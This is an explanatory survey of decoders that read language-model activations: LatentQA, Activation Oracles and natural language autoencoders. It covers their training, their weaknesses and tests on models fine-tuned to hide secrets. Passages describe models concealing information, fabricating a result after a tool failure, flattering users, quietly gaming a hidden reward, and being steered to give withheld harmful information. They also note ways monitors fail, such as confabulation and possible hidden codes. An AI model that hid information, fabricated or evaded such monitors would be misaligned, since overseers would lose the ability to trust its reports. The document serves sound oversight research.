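Most of the decoder's training questions are about how the studied model will behave in text it has not yet written. This matters for internals-only study because a researcher could in principle ask whether the model is about to flatter or mislead the user, and stop the model before it replies, although the answer would come from a copy of the same model.

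The same decoder can also change the studied model. The researcher writes a question and the answer they would like to be true, for example that the model's goal is to promote veganism. They then compute how the activation would have to change for the decoder to find that answer more likely:

$$\nabla_h \log P_\phi(a \mid h, q)$$

In practice, Pan and colleagues pass this gradient further back to adjust the studied model's weights. In their example, a model steered this way suggests a mushroom burger when asked for help with a dish.

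Unlike SelfIE's Reinforcement Control, this kind of steering doesn't require the decoder to generate text. A person supplies the answer, and the decoder only assigns it a probability. The edit itself therefore opens no text channel, though researchers usually let the edited model write afterwards to see what has changed.

Of the methods compared, only this one produced a statistically significant reduction in how much stereotypes affect the probabilities that Llama assigns to sentences. Pan and colleagues also used it to make models imitate Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and to make models give harmful information that they had been trained to withhold. None of the training questions covered these behaviours.

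Pan and colleagues found that the decoder improved with more data and with larger models. Barez and colleagues warn that a decoder trained on a small or narrow dataset may memorise it and fail to generalise. Another group later included the LatentQA data in a larger and more varied training set.

### Activation Oracles: one decoder for many questions

Earlier decoders were trained on one type of question and tested on similar ones. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out to build a decoder that would answer any question about any activation, including questions very unlike those in its training. They trained decoders, which they call Activation Oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

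An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, and then the question. The injection takes place after the oracle's second layer:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the activation from the studied model. Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, which the formula then scales to the length of $h_i$. The injected vector therefore always has a suitable length, which avoids the problem that made an untrained model describe event handlers as a small hill of earth. However, the oracle cannot use any information in the original length. Because the formula sets the scale, the same oracle can accept activations from several layers, differences between two models' activations,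 or the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder.

LatentQA replaced the placeholder's activation, whereas this formula adds to it. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacement, but during training the activations at the placeholders grew to 20 times their normal length when injected after the first layer, and to 100,000 times when injected after the second. Adding a vector of matched length prevented this. The oracle for Claude Haiku instead used replacement with a constant scale.

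The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind of question | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | LatentQA's dataset |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The text itself |

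The third kind requires no labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like from any text. Karvonen and colleagues used web pages and chat logs in equal parts. The oracle never receives the activations of the tokens it has to predict, so it must work from what other tokens' activations contain about the surrounding text. Oracles trained this way also become good at reconstructing the passage given to the studied model, which makes their successes harder to interpret.

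When the researchers trained the oracle on yes/no questions using activations always taken from the same position, such as the token just before the end, it did not generalise well to other positions. They therefore varied the position by a few tokens.

Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one GPU. Each open-weight oracle consists of the studied model and a LoRA adapter. The training program turns the adapter off to compute the activations and on to produce the answer. The oracle therefore produces its answer using the same weights that are under study, plus an adapter that is small compared with the model.

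### How variety in training affects unfamiliar tasks

Karvonen and colleagues compared four versions of each oracle: an untrained model, one trained only on system prompts, one also trained on the yes/no questions, and one trained on all three kinds of data. They tested these on tasks absent from the training set, in twelve combinations of model and task. The version trained on all three kinds of data scored best in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

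One of these tasks used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 invented people. The studied model read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle then had to answer a question about that person, such as what their favourite food was. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude Haiku, it was around 35% with any of the training mixtures, so more varied training data made no measurable difference.

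An accuracy of 14% is low, but the fine-tuned models had not learned the facts reliably either. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% when Karvonen and colleagues asked yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes/no questions than the models whose activations they were reading.

The full mixture is both larger and more varied, so the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each to separate the two effects. One was trained only on system prompts and yes/no questions, while 60% of the other's examples involved nearby text. The second did better on most tasks despite having far fewer examples of answering questions. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity seem to help.

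Varied training data also made results less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). On a test of whether a model had learned its user's gender, an oracle trained only on system prompts got 91% right with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. An oracle trained on the full mixture got similar scores across most of the range of learning rates.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran an audit, using the oracle to help work out what unknown fine-tuning had taught a model. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen and Gemma on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They then gave each model and its original version a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the difference between the two models' activations and wrote ten descriptions of it,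 which an agent built on GPT-5 used to guess the subject of the fine-tuning.

The average score was about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the right topic without noticing that the advice was bad. A higher score may not have been possible, because five of the six models behaved almost normally on other topics. The method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* scored the same, but its users had to tune it on about 100 trial outputs for each task. The oracle worked on differences between activations without any tuning, although it had never been trained on them.

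Across this audit and three tests with secret-keeping models, the best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four tasks. The researchers had trained each oracle on the original model's activations and then applied it to fine-tuned versions. Training an oracle on the altered model instead is not necessarily better. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle built on top of a model that hides a word rarely recovers that word.

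### Faults in the recipe, and what fixing them gained

Other researchers soon tried the released oracles on problems closer to those of AI safety. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked the oracle for Qwen3-32B what that model was doing at 77 points in its reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic puzzles. An AI judge rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. For example, when the model was working through a recursive sum or a puzzle about liars, the oracle described little more than the general type of problem.

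*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, June 2026) traced part of the trouble to the training data. Many of the LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain the answers. Training an oracle to answer such questions anyway rewards it for guessing or staying vague. The questions are also about what someone told the model, and seldom about the model's own reasoning.

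Bauer and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the nearby-text task. To predict the next words of a web page, an oracle needs information about the page's topic but very little about how the studied model interprets the page.

They wrote new questions with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a piece of the studied model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, yet plausibly answerable from the activations the studied model had computed by the end of the first part. To measure progress, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests with scores adjusted so that guessing earns 0.

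| Change to the original recipe | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions about the model's reasoning | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Nearby-text task uses the model's own reasoning | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Activations from five neighbouring layers, about 60–70% of the way through | Up by about 0.05 |
| Injection at twice the strength | Slightly up |
| All changes together | 0.244 to 0.435 |

The improved oracle is still often vague, although its score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details became more common at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the new questions, which encourage the oracle to make specific claims that may be false. As they added the other changes, the score for avoiding such errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They describe the improved oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use.

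Giving the oracle more activations also helped. When researchers asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen's own score when it answered the same question from the text. The oracle also invented details less often, roughly in proportion to the number of activations it received.

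Other attempts at improvement failed. Oracles trained for one narrow task could match a linear probe on it but never clearly beat it. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with an AI judge rewarding good answers, but the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with detailed criteria.

The first two changes in the table depend on long passages written by the model being studied. Generating them takes only computing time with an ordinary model, but if a model is considered too dangerous to be allowed to write, researchers would have to let it write the very text the study was meant to prevent. They might instead train the oracle on a safer version of the model and then apply it to the dangerous one. Karvonen and colleagues transferred oracles to fine-tuned copies in this way, but those copies differed from the original in only a few narrow ways.

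### Ways in which the question shapes the answer

An untrained Patchscope can decode an activation incorrectly. A decoder that answers questions can also give a wrong answer because of the question, which may contain information that isn't in the activation.

Jakkli and colleagues ran into this when studying what Chinese models conceal about politically sensitive subjects. An oracle would answer yes when asked whether Qwen was hiding information about organ harvesting. But the question named the subject, and the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, had learned the facts in its own training. On questions about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one that received them.

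Yes/no questions cause a different error. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to almost anything. When asked whether the studied model was giving an answer to please the user, the oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its token scores held information that its written answers did not. In 83% of comparisons, the score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a random answer given to please the user than for a random honest one.

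Bauer and colleagues believe this largely explains the poor results that Jakkli and colleagues reported on flattery. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also used the ranking measure and obtained only 60%. Their test used just 20 prompts and a larger Qwen model, so the two results are hard to compare.

Oracles may also favour whichever option comes last in the question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was being tested or in real use. They asked twice, once with "evaluation" last and once with "deployment" last, and averaged the difference between the two options' scores.

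The wording of the question also affects the results. Bauer and colleagues report that several AObench scores depend on how they phrased the question, and that rankings of "Yes" against "No" vary less than the share of correct answers does. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and reported the one that had done better on a separate set of prompts. This is fair when some correct answers are available. With an unfamiliar model there may be none, and then the researcher has no way to choose between two phrasings that produce different answers.

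Answers to open-ended questions about reasons seem to be the least reliable. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, choosing ones where the preceding text did not make the cause obvious. When they asked the oracle why, only about 10% of its answers were both specific and correct. In another case, the model was counting arrangements of plates, and the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When they asked the oracle to predict the result of a sum before the model had written it, 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

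The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions. Given four possible explanations, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three questions.

A reader can't tell from the oracle's style when an answer is wrong. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), reports that oracles "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty.

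Asking an oracle how confident it is does not help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on naming a word that a model had learned to hide, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. One oracle answered correctly in one sample and incorrectly in another, and stated 100% confidence both times. For the newest model, Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average when the answer was wrong.

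Two other measures of confidence worked better. The first is to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer comes up, which gave 75% for the right answer in that pair and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter on the same kind of task, keeping only answers on which at least eight out of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but fewer than one case in five passed the filter.

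The second method is to list the possible answers in advance and compare the probabilities that the oracle assigns to them. Torrielli and colleagues found that this separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method, and it more than doubled accuracy for one of the oracles. A fixed list excludes generic words such as "secret", which compete with the hidden word in free text. Scoring a list also produces no new text, whereas repeated sampling produces twenty answers instead of one, but researchers can use a list only if they can already name the candidates.

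## Natural language autoencoders: training a description to rebuild the activation

To train an oracle, researchers need a correct answer to every question, and they rarely have one when the question is about a model's own reasoning. A natural language autoencoder trains a decoder without these answers. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

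Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. The describing model receives no question, so it cannot take its answer from the question's wording, as oracles sometimes do. The team therefore considers its output stronger evidence than an oracle's. The method also suits the start of an investigation, when researchers may not yet know what to ask.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a design similar to the natural language autoencoder in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev independently built a working version at about the same time as Anthropic and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev compares the training signal to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should return roughly the original sentence. Chalnev's version was for Qwen3-8B and limited each description to 128 tokens.

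### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The method uses three copies of the studied model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbalizer (AV), writes the descriptions, and the third, the activation reconstructor (AR), turns them back into vectors.

The verbalizer always receives the same prompt, an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. A placeholder token marks where the vector goes. The researchers scale the activation to a fixed length and substitute it for the placeholder's embedding, the vector that would normally enter the first layer. The verbalizer then samples a description of up to about 500 tokens.

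The fixed length is much greater than an ordinary embedding's. As a rule of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set it so that about three quarters of the studied model's activations at that layer are shorter. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can process it.

The reconstructor has only the first $\ell$ layers of the model, where $\ell$ is the layer the activation came from. In most of the Claude experiments, layer $\ell$ was two thirds of the way through the network. The reconstructor processes the description inside a short prompt that presents it as a summary of some text. It never generates text itself, but applies a learned matrix and offset to its activation at the last token to produce the reconstruction, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.

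Training both halves reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer. The size of this error depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

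$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

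Some researchers base the objective on the angle between the original and rebuilt activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses one minus the cosine of this angle, and Chalnev also trained on the cosine. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice one minus the cosine, so the two objectives are equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before computing the error, so the score doesn't reflect any information in an activation's length.

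### Starting from another model's summaries

Training does not work well if both halves start as plain copies of the studied model. The verbalizer has never processed a vector from a late layer as if it were a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. In some early runs, the text became unreadable to people while the FVE went up. The reconstructor had evidently learned to extract information about the activation from it anyway.

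The researchers therefore added an earlier stage of training, called a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the studied model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The prompt for these summaries tells Opus that a language model has to predict what comes next, and asks for the four or five features the model must be "thinking about" at that point. The last feature has to describe the end of the passage. One passage about Korean history stops partway through the word "Joseon". Opus noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the expected account of a cabinet meeting, and its last feature was the need to complete the dynasty's name.

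Opus never sees the studied model's activations, so it guesses from the text what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of chatbot conversations, where Opus might make assumptions about the assistant's personality. The summaries' style persists through later training, so a finished verbalizer still writes short paragraphs about what the text is and what should come next.

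### How the two halves train together

After the warm start, nobody supplies any more summaries. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of activations and sample several descriptions of each from the verbalizer.
2. Adjust the reconstructor so that it rebuilds the activations more accurately from those descriptions.
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that it writes descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations more accurately.

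The second part is ordinary regression. The descriptions are the inputs, the original activations are the targets, and the reconstructor's weights $\theta$ follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}_\theta(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

The third part is harder because a description consists of separately sampled words. A small change in the verbalizer's weights changes the probability of each word, but there is no smooth path from the reconstruction error back through the words themselves. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries several descriptions and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a description is its negative reconstruction error:

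$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}_\theta(z) \rVert_2^2$$

For models with public weights, they use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation with one another. If the descriptions in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the $i$-th receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of descriptions with a positive score and lowers the probability of the others. Comparing descriptions within a group keeps a description from scoring lower just because its activation is harder to rebuild than others. The update treats the reconstructor as fixed, even though the reconstructor also changes at every step.

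Rewarding reconstruction alone could still push the verbalizer towards unreadable text. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it had after the warm start, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h,z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{AV}_\phi \,\Vert\, \mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}}\right).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of the warm-started version, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that change. A strange string of symbols has a very low probability under the warm-started version, so training favors it only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set β to 0.01 when they applied the recipe to Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

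Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replace the error in the reward with its logarithm. They introduced the logarithm because a few of Gemma's activations are extremely long and produced huge errors. Scaling all activations to the same length later removed this problem. In informal tests, dropping the logarithm slowed training but produced much better writing for the same FVE.

Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each, so the verbalizer wrote just over a million descriptions of up to 150 tokens each. If the model under study were dangerous, a copy of it would write all of these descriptions before anyone had used the finished tool, although only the reconstructor would need to process them.

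### Reconstruction scores and costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and several open models. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

Others have since repeated the process with the released code or their own. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, the independent developer ceselder reports a smaller gain than Anthropic's, measured on only 20 prompts. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* started much higher and finished near the top of Anthropic's range.

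| Studied model | FVE after the warm start | FVE at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.33 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B run took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours. The warm start and the summaries took additional compute. For a frontier model, the whole process may be too expensive for many groups, because it involves training two full-sized language models together.

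An autoencoder trained on one version of a model seems to work on later fine-tuned versions, so researchers may not need to train a new one for each version. Anthropic's researchers usually start their autoencoders from an early version of each Claude model and report good transfer, though they did not study it carefully. If this holds up, researchers could train a verbalizer on a safer version of a dangerous model, as they could with an oracle.

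Using the tool also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per description, decoding one layer of a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to decode in full, and they usually choose sections to examine.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions by averaging activations over up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across the tokens. When a model made up a result after a tool failed, signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window grew longer than the passage. When a model was hiding a secret word, the word showed up mostly at the start of its reply, and any averaging made it harder to recover. An investigator who doesn't know what to look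 for therefore won't know which window size to choose.

### How informative the descriptions become

Descriptions can become better at reconstructing the activation without becoming more useful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of usefulness. In each test, they knew something that the activation should contain, and a grader had to work it out from the verbalizer's description. Examples included user traits implied by the conversation, such as gender or occupation, and whether a mark in a long list of multiple-choice questions consistently pointed to the right answer or a wrong one.

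Scores rose during training on all five tests for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test. It scored highest of the three on four of the five tests, even though its FVE was the lowest throughout. FVE is therefore a poor way to rank autoencoders for different models. This comparison does not show that reconstruction is unimportant, because the studied models and training budgets also differed.

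The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would also do very well on these tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing versions of a verbalizer, but not for showing that decoding activations reveals anything that reading the text would not.

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests to fill this gap. They looked for facts that Qwen3-8B might use to predict text but could not report well when asked, such as the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of a student writing in English. They asked Qwen each question in 32 ways, giving it either the text or descriptions of a few activations from that text. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions.

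Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen when it read the text itself. So when the studied model is weak, a stronger model that reads the same text may be a better source of such facts than the weak model's activations. This isn't an option when the studied model is the most capable one available.

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores through training, averaging over twelve runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 of the 500 steps. After that, they diverged:

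| Test | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| Naming a model's secret word | Mostly kept improving |
| Naming a concept that researchers had added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
| Detecting that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No clear improvement |
| Estimating a blog author's age | No clear improvement |
| Dating a book | Declined |
| Naming the technique behind an unwritten mathematical solution | Declined |

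Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing think that in the last two cases, the verbalizer may have dropped useful information to make room for details that help rebuild the vector. The name of a mathematical technique may be the most valuable phrase in a description for an auditor, yet account for very little of the activation's variance.

They improved most of the scores by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, so training doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for mentioning information found only in other layers.

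Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a verbalizer is a good starting point for an oracle. They took verbalizers for Opus 4.6 from four stages of training and fine-tuned them on the questions from LatentQA. All four did better than an oracle trained directly from Opus, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably make the oracle better. A first stage that used much less compute, similar to the nearby-text task for Activation Oracles, often worked about as well.

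### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Researchers can use the reconstructor to run a test that the earlier decoders do not offer. They change a few words in a description, turn the new version into an activation, and see whether the studied model's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the edited words correspond to something the model uses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a poem. Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. By the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model already represents "rabbit". The new experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

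The researchers decoded the activation at the line break, before Opus had written the second line. The description mentioned a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and offered "habit" and "rabbit" as likely words. The researchers inferred from the repeated mentions that Opus was planning a rhyme, though the description did not say so outright. It also included phrases that were not in the prompt, such as one about "wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic gives as an example of confabulation.

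The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. They left the rest unchanged, including the invented phrases.

**Rebuilding the activation.** The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}})$$

Neither reconstruction is accurate enough to replace the original activation, but the two should share many errors. Subtracting one from the other removes those shared errors and leaves mostly the change from rabbit to mouse.

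**Steering the model.** They added this difference to the original activation at the line break, at the layer on which they had trained the autoencoder:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the activation (it is unrelated to the scaling of the verbalizer's input). They left every other token unchanged and let Opus write the second line.

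At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were now "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At every strength, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

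The result is good evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a relevant change in the activation. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers trained the autoencoder at the layer that earlier work linked to planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the weaker result for Opus.

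In the poem experiment, however, the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the difference vector might just make the model more likely to write that word, whatever its plan was. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward.

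The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the activation at the end of the line of code. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit did not add an odd number for the model to copy, so a simple push towards certain words is a less likely explanation. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

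### What a good reconstruction does not guarantee

The loss does not require a description to be readable. The warm start and the KL penalty help keep the text in ordinary English, but they only limit the drift away from it and don't remove the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the quality of the writing declined steadily during training. They saw no hidden codes in the output of their finished verbalizers, but they think such codes would probably emerge with enough training.

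A verbalizer could also score well by quoting the passage, since the studied model computes the activation from it. Descriptions are too short to reproduce a long text, but they don't need all of it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A readable description might therefore score well while adding little to what a reader could learn from the end of the passage.

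The loss does not require a description to be true either, and a false description can still help a reconstructor. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev's decoder turned a passage about Alice giving apples to Bob into a description of Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were still specific enough for their reconstructions to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

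Researchers in the MATS training programme tested this directly in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. In summer 2026, they trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from normal summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement about the text false. Claude mostly complied. For example, it described a workshop on Latin American textiles as a workshop on a craft from Portuguese fishing villages.

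| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders had almost the same reconstruction score, although one's claims were true about ten times as often as the other's. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the autoencoder that started out making false claims, and it made the normal one less truthful. It was good at removing irrelevant material, however. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. The sentence took up space without helping reconstruction, because it was the same for every activation.

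False claims can help the reconstructor if they vary consistently with the text. If a verbalizer always described Latin American textiles as Portuguese, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the substitution. Another explanation is that a few true words supply most of the useful information. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary reached 0.67.

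The experiment used Qwen, a small, older model, and a fifth of the documents in the original recipe. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, with a lower FVE of 0.61. The Qwen result still shows that a high FVE does not guarantee accurate descriptions.

An obvious remedy is to reward true claims as well. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the text and what was likely to follow, and added its score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by writing vague descriptions. Adding the score only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. But Opus could check only claims about the text, and the scoring rules neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the studied model's inner state.

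## What decoders have revealed in unreleased and secret-keeping models

Some of the best evidence about decoders comes from models that researchers trained to hide something. Because the researchers planted the secret, they can check a decoder's claim about the model's inner state, which nobody can do using only the text the model was reading. Audits of new models before release are closer to real use, but the auditors don't know the right answer in advance.

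### Models trained to hide a word

In the party game Taboo, a player gives hints about a word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tested an Activation Oracle on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to play the game with a different word, such as "gold", "moon" or "cloud". Each copy's word never appeared in its fine-tuning data. Nine tenths of that data was ordinary chat, so the fine-tuning was less likely to leave obvious traces in the activations.

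The researchers prompted each model to reveal its word, a request it had learned to deflect, and collected its activations. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time. The best older interpretability method, based on the logit lens, scored 4%. Guessing the same one of the 20 words every time would have scored 5%. The oracle could not have copied the word from the prompt, which did not contain it.

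Accuracy depended heavily on which activations the oracle received. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's system-prompt questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given a single activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At that point, the model has processed the demand but has not started its reply.

The same paper tested two other kinds of secret. Some models had learned the user's gender during fine-tuning and denied knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best older interpretability method.

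On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that uses no internals. That method starts a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model complete it. Researchers who won't let the model generate text could not use this method.

Natural language autoencoders can also recover hidden words without being prompted for them. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing twelve secret-keeping models. They took the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for the original four models and, without further training, used them to generate a description at every position of each conversation. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

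The most informative part of the experiment compares models that read exactly the same text. At one position in a prompt asking for the secret word, the verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B produced three different descriptions:

| Hidden word | Description at the same position |
|---|---|
| Moon | Trivia about "the moon/planet", perhaps asking for the name of a celestial body |
| Ship | A word puzzle with associations for "ship" |
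| Snow | A word game with vocabulary for snow, ice and weather |

Across all the prompts of this kind, descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at 2.8% at most. This information must have come from the activations, because the models all read the same text, which contained none of the three words, and the verbalizers were built from the original models, before anyone had taught those models to hide a word. These results therefore cannot be explained by the common objection that decoders may only reconstruct the text the studied model was reading and then reason from it, which researchers call text inversion.

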